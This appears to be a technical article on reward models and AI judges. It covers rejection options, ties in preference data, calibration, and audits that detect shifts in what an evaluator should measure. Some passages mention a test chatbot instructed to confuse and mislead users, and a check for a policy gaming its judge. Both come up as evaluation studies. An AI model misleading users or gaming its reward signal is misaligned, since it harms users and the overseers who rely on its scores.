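A customer-service chatbot may need to hand a question to a person when none of its answers is acceptable. A model trained only on pairs can pick the best of 32 bad answers, but nothing in its training defines "bad". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting annotators reject every answer. The score becomes

R(x, y) = log P(annotator picks y) − log P(annotator rejects all).

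Adding the same constant to every answer's score now changes the predicted rate of rejection, so the data determine the constant. A score above 0 means an annotator is more likely to accept the answer than reject it. The standard for acceptance still depends on the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer.

Rho and Lee report that a system that always returns the highest-scoring answer lets through more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 candidates as with one. More candidates mean more chances for a scoring error. If every answer to a hard prompt is bad and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting a misleadingly high score, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of 32 will get such a score. Rho and Lee instead generate answers in small batches and stop when one passes a calibrated threshold. If none passes,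 the system can decline to answer. Their method cut false acceptances by 70 per cent.

The zero point depends on keeping rejections at their natural frequency. Suppose annotators see two answers at a time and reject both in 20 per cent of cases, and a developer resamples the data to make that 50 per cent. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by log 4, or about 1.4. An answer with an even chance of acceptance would then appear to have only a 20 per cent chance. Developers can also lose the information about rejections entirely. According to Rho and Lee, one preference dataset labelled cases where neither answer was valid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

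Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) sets it at a chosen percentile of the scores given to a language model's answers to that prompt. This removes the effect of the constant, but the top 5 per cent of answers to an impossible question may still all be wrong.

### When two answers are almost equal

In one pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset labels the first as better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites earlier work that trained ten reward models on this dataset. On average, those models scored the two answers only 0.003 apart.

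Many datasets give annotators no way to call such a pair a tie. Liu and colleagues study the effect using the Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, then

P(y₁ wins) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + θe^(r₂)),

with the same formula reversed for y₂. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and with θ = 5 two equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets the model as a judge who cannot tell two competitors apart when the difference between them is below some threshold.

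If annotators must pick a winner and break ties at random, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns score differences that are too small on the Rao-Kupper scale. If developers discard the ties instead, the differences are too large. The table shows both effects for θ = 5.

| True score difference | Chance of a tie | Learned difference, forced choices | Learned difference, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
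| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 19% | 2.15 | 4.40 |

The answers are in the same order in every column, so picking the best answer to one prompt gives the same result. But in reinforcement learning, the same annotators' opinions would affect the policy two to three times as strongly if the developers had discarded ties instead of forcing annotators to choose.

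The correct column depends on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares the Rao-Kupper model with the Davidson model, which gives the same odds of a win against a loss as Bradley-Terry. If Davidson's model is correct, discarding ties causes no distortion. The forced-choice scores correctly predict what people choose when they have to, and are misleading only if we read them as the strength of a preference.

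Liu and colleagues propose a correction for data with forced choices. With the tie parameter θ set to 5, it raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 54 to 56 per cent of decided comparisons. But when two language models labelled ties in the dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553, or about 2 per cent of pairs at most. Ties should be much more common if θ is 5, so the correction may have helped for some other reason. There were no human tie labels to check these counts against.

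*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a similar model for video. It trains a reward model on human choices that include ties, because the plain Bradley-Terry loss often gave tied videos clearly different scores.

A pair can also look like a tie because annotators disagree. If half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, Bradley-Terry gives both answers the same score, just as it does when nobody can tell them apart. Replacing individual votes with the majority verdict can inflate the score difference. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer an answer, the correct difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With only the majority label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the difference grows, so training can push it past 0.41.

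### The ties test in RewardBench 2

Some questions have several equally correct answers. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, includes 102 such questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, without strongly favouring one of the seven.

The test combines two measures. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5 and 3, and a wrong answer scores 2. The model passes the first measure but fails the second, because the two correct answers are 2 points apart and "green" is only 1 point above the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with these scores would favour "red"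 over "green" more strongly than "green" over the wrong answer.

The table gives results for some of the models that Malik and colleagues tested.

| Model | Ties score | Average over all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

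The model with the highest average was almost 10 points behind LMUnit on ties, so skill at picking a single correct answer does not guarantee sensible score differences. Training data also had a large effect. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on ties when trained on one dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. A reward model based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored only 60.6 when trained on the same two datasets.

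Ties scores were less closely related to success at picking the best of 16 answers than were scores on most other parts of the benchmark. This is expected because picking an answer depends only on the order of the answers' scores. The test also cannot detect a wrong constant added to every score for a prompt, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

### Calibration when people disagree

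Developers often calibrate a model using one "correct" label per example. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured what this loses when annotators disagree. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a model's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities, so a larger T makes the probabilities less extreme. Dogah chose T once using single labels and once using the full distribution of human answers, then compared both sets of probabilities with the distribution of human answers on new examples.

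The study used image classifiers and language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each image had about 51 human labels, and each sentence pair had 100. Dogah measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and human probabilities, summed over the possible labels. Calibrating on single labels gave a higher error than calibrating on full label distributions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. For one language model, the error was 0.318 with single labels and 0.265 with full distributions.

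Some gap was almost certain, because Dogah fitted one of the two temperatures to the same kind of label that the test used. The gap for language may also be large because the sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, while the single-label calibration apparently used ordinary examples. If so, the comparison combines a change of inputs with the change of labels. The image result measures the effect of the labels more cleanly, and that effect is small. Dogah did not test reward models, but preference data are probably closer to the ambiguous sentences than to the images, which people mostly agreed on.

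### Training with calibrated probabilities

Instead of asking which answer is better, a developer can ask a judge how likely an answer is to be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this on mathematics problems. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a problem and an answer, and gives probabilities for the options "correct" and "incorrect" without seeing the reference answer. To cancel any bias towards the option listed first, Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question in both orders and average the results. They then convert the average p into a reward:

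reward = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

This turns a raw 80 per cent into about 71 per cent. They chose the two numbers using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and kept them fixed during training.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. At each of 100 training steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight and makes answers above the average more likely.

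Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the same training with four different rewards: the calibrated judge, an ordinary judge, the answer key and a random reward. The ordinary judge used the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure as the calibrated judge, but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, and each judge's average calibration error on the answers the policy wrote during training.

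| Reward | Accuracy after training | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated judge was about as useful as the answer key. Training with a random reward did not produce the same gain, so the gain did not come from training alone. The judge's calibration also held as the policy changed. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, compared with 9 to 13 points for the ordinary judge. The policy showed no sign of having learned to write wrong answers that the judge overrated.

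However, halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The calibrated judge led the ordinary one by 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each result comes from a single training run.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this result to the 57 per cent of groups in which the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left almost nothing useful to learn from either judge. The calibrated judge ranked answers better in the other groups. When only one answer was right, it gave that answer the highest reward 59.3 per cent of the time, against 52.3 per cent for the ordinary judge.

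Another reason is probably that GRPO measures each answer's score against the group average. If a judge gives a right answer 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, lowering both by 0.1 changes neither answer's distance from the average. To the extent that the ordinary judge underrated all the answers in a group equally, its error did not affect training. Better calibration helps here only if it changes the differences between scores within a group, but it would matter much more in an accept-or-reject decision.

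The calibrated judge did less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the original policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, and added partial credit to the reward for the steps before the first error. The judge assigned answers an average probability of 28 per cent of being correct, but only 17 per cent were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1 per cent with the judge and 75.3 per cent with the answer key, but the difference could be due to chance. Partial credit is probably not the problem, because combining it with the answer key gave 75.7 per cent.

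### New answers or a new question

As the policy learns, the judge has to score answers unlike those used to calibrate it. This is an input shift, because the correct verdict on any given answer stays the same. Moving to harder problems is also an input shift, and it may explain why the judge overestimated how likely answers to those problems were to be right. In the calibration data, 36 per cent of answers were right, compared with 17 per cent on the hard problems. In the main experiment the share was much higher than in the calibration data, and the judge slightly underestimated how likely answers were to be right. If only the share of right answers had changed, a reward of 50 per cent on the hard problems should have been about 27 per cent. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

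Using a pairwise reward model to decide whether an answer is correct is an objective shift. The better of two wrong answers should win a comparison but fail a correctness check. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this with the Skywork model with the highest average in the RewardBench 2 table. When they converted its raw scores directly into probabilities, the average probability was 90 per cent, but only 47 per cent of the answers were correct.

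They then calibrated both this model and their own judge with 100 labels per task. The table shows the Brier scores after calibration, where lower is better.

| Task | Calibrated judge | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer correct? | 0.184 | 0.217 |
| Preference pairs (RM-Bench) | 0.160 | 0.079 |
| Preferred answer (RewardBench 2) | 0.214 | 0.153 |

Each model did better than the other on the kind of question it was built to answer, the Skywork model on preferences and the judge on correctness. The Skywork model is less than a third of the judge's size, which could explain why it did worse on correctness but not why it did better on preferences.

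Calibration corrected the Skywork model's average but could not fix its ranking of answers, because this kind of calibration applies the same increasing function to every score. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the judge. The correctness test used one answer per problem, so every comparison was between answers to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how scores compare across prompts, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Calibration cannot remove a constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

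## Checking whether a judge still measures the intended outcome

Agnihotri and Kapoor could track their judge's errors throughout training because every mathematics problem came with an answer key. Most tasks have no key, and getting trusted verdicts on every answer, from people or expensive models, costs too much. *CJE* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents Causal Judge Evaluation, a method and software for such tasks. A developer pays for trusted verdicts, called target labels, on a small random sample of answers, uses them to correct a cheap judge's scores, and then checks the correction on each new system.

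### How Causal Judge Evaluation works

Suppose a company wants to compare several chatbots. Each chatbot answers the same prompts, and a judge that is cheap to run gives every answer a score S. For a random sample of one chatbot's answers, the company also collects a label Y, which measures the outcome it cares about.

The company then fits a function f that turns scores into expected labels. The simplest version uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. If answers scored 0.8 have an average label of 0.7 and an equal number of answers scored 0.9 have an average label of 0.6, it gives both groups 0.65. Another version also accounts for answer length, because judges often favour long answers. In both versions, the average of f over the labelled sample equals the average label.

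A chatbot's estimated level is the average of f(S) over all its answers. For a new chatbot, this is correct only if

E_new[Y − f(S)] = 0.

Landesberg and Narayan call this condition transport. To test it, the company labels perhaps 50 to 200 random answers from the new chatbot and runs a t-test on the average gap between label and calibrated score. If the gap is clearly not zero, the company either recalibrates with the new labels or declines to report a level for that chatbot.

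### Five chatbots and one failed calibration

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the target labels were ratings from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration to the base system and tested it on the other four.

| System | Model and instructions | Transport test |
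|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary instructions | – |
| Clone | The same, with a different random seed | pass |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary instructions | pass |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine different answers and pick the best for the user | pass |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user | fail |

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 rated the unhelpful system's answers 0.31 lower on average than the calibrated scores predicted.

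*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample from the experiment and found that the judge had scored the unhelpful answers low. On 20 prompts, the judge scored them 0.54 below the base system's answers, and GPT-5 rated them 0.65 below. But the base system rarely wrote such bad answers, so the calibration data contained little information about what a very low score meant. Isotonic regression gives every score below the labelled range the same value as the lowest score inside it, and here that value was probably far too high.

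This is an input shift, because GPT-5's standard stayed the same while the answers changed. The transport test would also detect an objective shift, since it compares the scores with fresh labels. To find out which shift has happened, a developer could collect new labels for some of the old answers. If the gap between scores and labels appears there too, the objective has changed.

Calibration improved the estimated levels much more than the ranking. Across a range of sample sizes, the raw scores put 91 per cent of system pairs in the right order, and calibration using answer length raised this to 94 per cent. In the most favourable setting, with 5 per cent of the base answers labelled, the figure reached 99 per cent. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which was easy to place last. For the other systems, calibration cut the typical error in the estimated level from 0.083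 to about 0.025. The usual 95 per cent intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

These results show that a small model can stand in for a larger one that follows the same grading instructions, but they are weaker evidence about human opinion. In Landesberg and Narayan's check against physicians' grades of medical answers, two judges overstated quality by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5 per cent of the labels, the estimates were within about 2 points, although this was a single run on existing grades.

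In another experiment, GPT-4o mini judged whether computer programs would pass their tests. The calibration again failed for a deliberately unhelpful system. It also failed for an ordinary-looking system, GPT-4o mini itself, whose programs passed 6.5 percentage points less often than the calibrated scores predicted. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the second failure to the judge's preference for its own work. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini cannot spot the kinds of mistakes it makes.

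A pass is less informative than a failure. In Sood's sample, the differences between GPT-5's ratings and those predicted from the judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2. At that spread, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of about 0.08 with 50 labels, or about 0.04 with 200. Two good chatbots could easily differ by less than that. The test can also miss errors that cancel out, since the average gap is zero if the calibrated scores are 0.2 too high for half the answers and 0.2 too low for the rest.

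### What unlabelled data cannot show

Because labels are slow and expensive, developers often monitor only the inputs and the evaluator's outputs. This can reveal an input shift but not a pure objective shift. We can write the joint distribution of inputs x and correct values y as

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

A pure objective shift changes P(y | x) but not P(x). The monitor uses only x and the evaluator's output, which depends only on x, so anything it calculates has the same distribution as before the shift. Its probability of raising an alarm is therefore equal to its false-alarm rate.

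Suppose Zen's network evaluates a thousand Go positions, and the organisers then lower the komi from 7.5 to 6.5. The positions and the network's estimates stay the same, so no statistic based on them can show that some of the estimates are now wrong. Comparing several networks doesn't help if they were all trained with a komi of 7.5.

Solozobov (2026) ran this kind of test on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Lenders have a strong reason to want monitoring without labels, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Solozobov tracked the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores, and two measures of its confidence. Changing the loan outcomes without changing the inputs had no effect on these measures in any time period. This was guaranteed, because none of them uses the outcomes,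 but it means they can't detect a change in outcomes alone. Ordinary changes in the data, however, pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later periods. The presence or absence of an alarm therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluator is still right.

Many real changes of objective also change the inputs. Go players who know the new komi choose different moves, and a company that rewrites its grading guidelines may retrain its chatbot to match. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that unlabelled data can reveal such changes, but a monitor that uses only unlabelled data detects just the change in inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised methods assume that inputs and correct values often change together, and that they fail when only the correct values change.

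In Go, this problem is easy to solve because anyone can read the new komi and recount a finished board. If the target is human opinion, a developer may have no written rule to check against and must collect new labels.

### What reweighting can repair

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests remedies for both kinds of change in systems that act only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise leave the case to someone else. Before deployment, the developer uses labelled cases to certify that, for example, at least 90 per cent of the predictions the system acts on are correct. The certificate is valid only if later cases come from the same distribution.

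These tests used models that sort users' requests by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the available categories. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30 per cent, only 75.3 per cent of the accepted predictions were correct.

Reweighting can correct for this change because the right category for each request is still the same. It weights each old example in proportion to how much more or less common its type has become. If out-of-scope requests rise from 6.25 per cent, their share in the study's evaluation data, to 30 per cent, each old out-of-scope example counts 30/6.25 = 4.8 times and every other example counts 70/93.75 = 0.75 times. With the exact frequencies, reweighting raised precision to 93.5 per cent, but the system acted on only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated frequencies, the system acted on 68.7 per cent, but precision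 was 86.7 per cent, below the 90 per cent target.

To imitate an objective shift, Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the confident, correct predictions into errors. Because the requests are the same, the weight for each input, P_new(x)/P_old(x), is 1, and reweighting changes nothing. Recalibrating on new labels did help with a 5 per cent shift, giving a precision of 91.3 per cent, although the system acted on only 51.7 per cent of requests. With a 10 per cent shift, none of the runs could certify any threshold.

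Another test used a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. It detected a 2.5 per cent shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time. If each probe was one request, the monitor had only about 100 labels, which would contain at most two or three of the new errors. It also needed strong evidence at each check, because so many checks would otherwise produce false alarms.

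Causal Judge Evaluation is also sensitive to label frequencies. In a test on pairs of chatbot answers, the first answer won about 51 per cent of the time. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on data in which it won only 30 per cent, their estimates were 0.14 too low. An older correction had almost no bias because it uses the judge's separate error rates for wins and losses, which don't depend on how common wins are. But it was less precise when the frequencies matched, and it would also fail if people changed their minds about which answers should win.

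### How many labels a rare reversal takes

Lowering the komi from 7.5 to 6.5 reverses the winner in about 0.7 per cent of human games. Suppose a new grading rule reverses a judge's verdicts equally rarely, and a reviewer can identify each reversal with certainty. A random audit of n cases finds none with probability

(1 − 0.007)ⁿ.

| Random cases reviewed | Chance of finding no reversal |
|---|---|
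| 50 | 70% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 427 | 5% |
| 656 | 1% |

An audit of 100 cases therefore misses the problem about half the time. Finding no reversals in those cases rules out only reversal rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

It takes many more labels to show that reversals are acceptably rare. An audit of 299 cases with no reversals would show that the rate is below 1 per cent. But if the true rate is 0.7 per cent, an audit of that size has only a 12 per cent chance of finding none. A developer would need roughly 6,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of passing a suitable test, because 0.7 per cent is so close to the 1 per cent limit. In a similar example from Priye and colleagues, a developer wants to certify that 50 groups each have an error rate below 10 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of success for each group. The developer needs 450 labelled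 cases per group if the true rate is 5 per cent and 13,407 if it is 9 per cent.

These figures assume that one case is enough to reveal an error, as it is when someone recounts the score on a finished Go board. But if a network gives Black a 50 per cent chance of winning from an opening position, the result of one game can't prove it wrong. The audit would then have to detect a change of 0.7 percentage points in the overall win rate, and would need about 40,000 games to have an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

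### Sampling close cases on purpose

An audit can find reversals sooner by concentrating on close cases. Suppose the overall reversal rate is 0.7 per cent, and the 5 per cent of cases that are close contain six out of every seven reversals. The reversal rate among close cases is then 0.6/5 = 12 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one reversal requires reviewing 24 close cases, compared with 427 cases chosen at random from the full set.

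Auditing close cases only works if the developer can tell which cases are close under the new rule. When the komi in Go changes from 7.5 to 6.5, the developer can look for games where Black's predicted lead before komi is near 7 points. Looking for win probabilities near 50 per cent would miss the settled games that the new komi reverses, because the old network is confident about them.

A judge's scores may also be too coarse to identify close cases. In the public sample, Sood found that 61 per cent of the judge's scores for the base system were exactly 0.85. When two systems answered the same prompt, the judge gave both answers the same score in 23 of 49 pairs, so reviewing only ties would still mean reviewing nearly half the pairs. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26 pairs, but 18 of those 26 involved the unhelpful system. On the remaining eight, it agreed with GPT-5 four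 times.

The judge made errors even when GPT-5 rated two answers far apart. Sood also compared the base system's answers across different prompts. When GPT-5's ratings differed by more than 0.3 and the judge did not tie, the judge preferred the lower-rated answer 18 per cent of the time. An audit of ties would miss these errors. The percentage is only a rough guide because the comparisons reuse the same 480 answers many times.

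The developer also needs to know each case's chance of selection. Otherwise, a sample full of close cases will make reversals look much more common than they are. If case i had a probability πᵢ of selection, and rᵢ is 1 for a reversal and 0 otherwise, then an unbiased estimate of the overall rate among N cases is

(1/N) × Σ rᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the reviewed cases. The documentation for *CJE* warns that hand-picked cases with unknown selection probabilities can reverse a comparison between systems without any warning sign.

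Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases are close, and the developer reviews 100 close cases and 100 others, each picked at random. If the review finds 12 reversals among the close cases and none among the others, the developer would estimate about 60 reversals in total, or 0.6 per cent of all cases. But the 9,500 other cases could still contain up to about 280 reversals, at 95 per cent confidence. If they contained just 10, as in the example above, the developer would have to review about 2,500 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

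The measure of closeness can also become outdated. *Time to Retrain?* warns that methods using a particular metric to choose cases for labelling are vulnerable to changes in the data or the model. A developer can guard against this by always reviewing some random cases too, including ones where the judge is confident. Random review matters most when the new rule has little to do with the old margin. For example, if a company decides to reject any answer that cites an invented source, the affected answers may include some that the judge scored well above every alternative.
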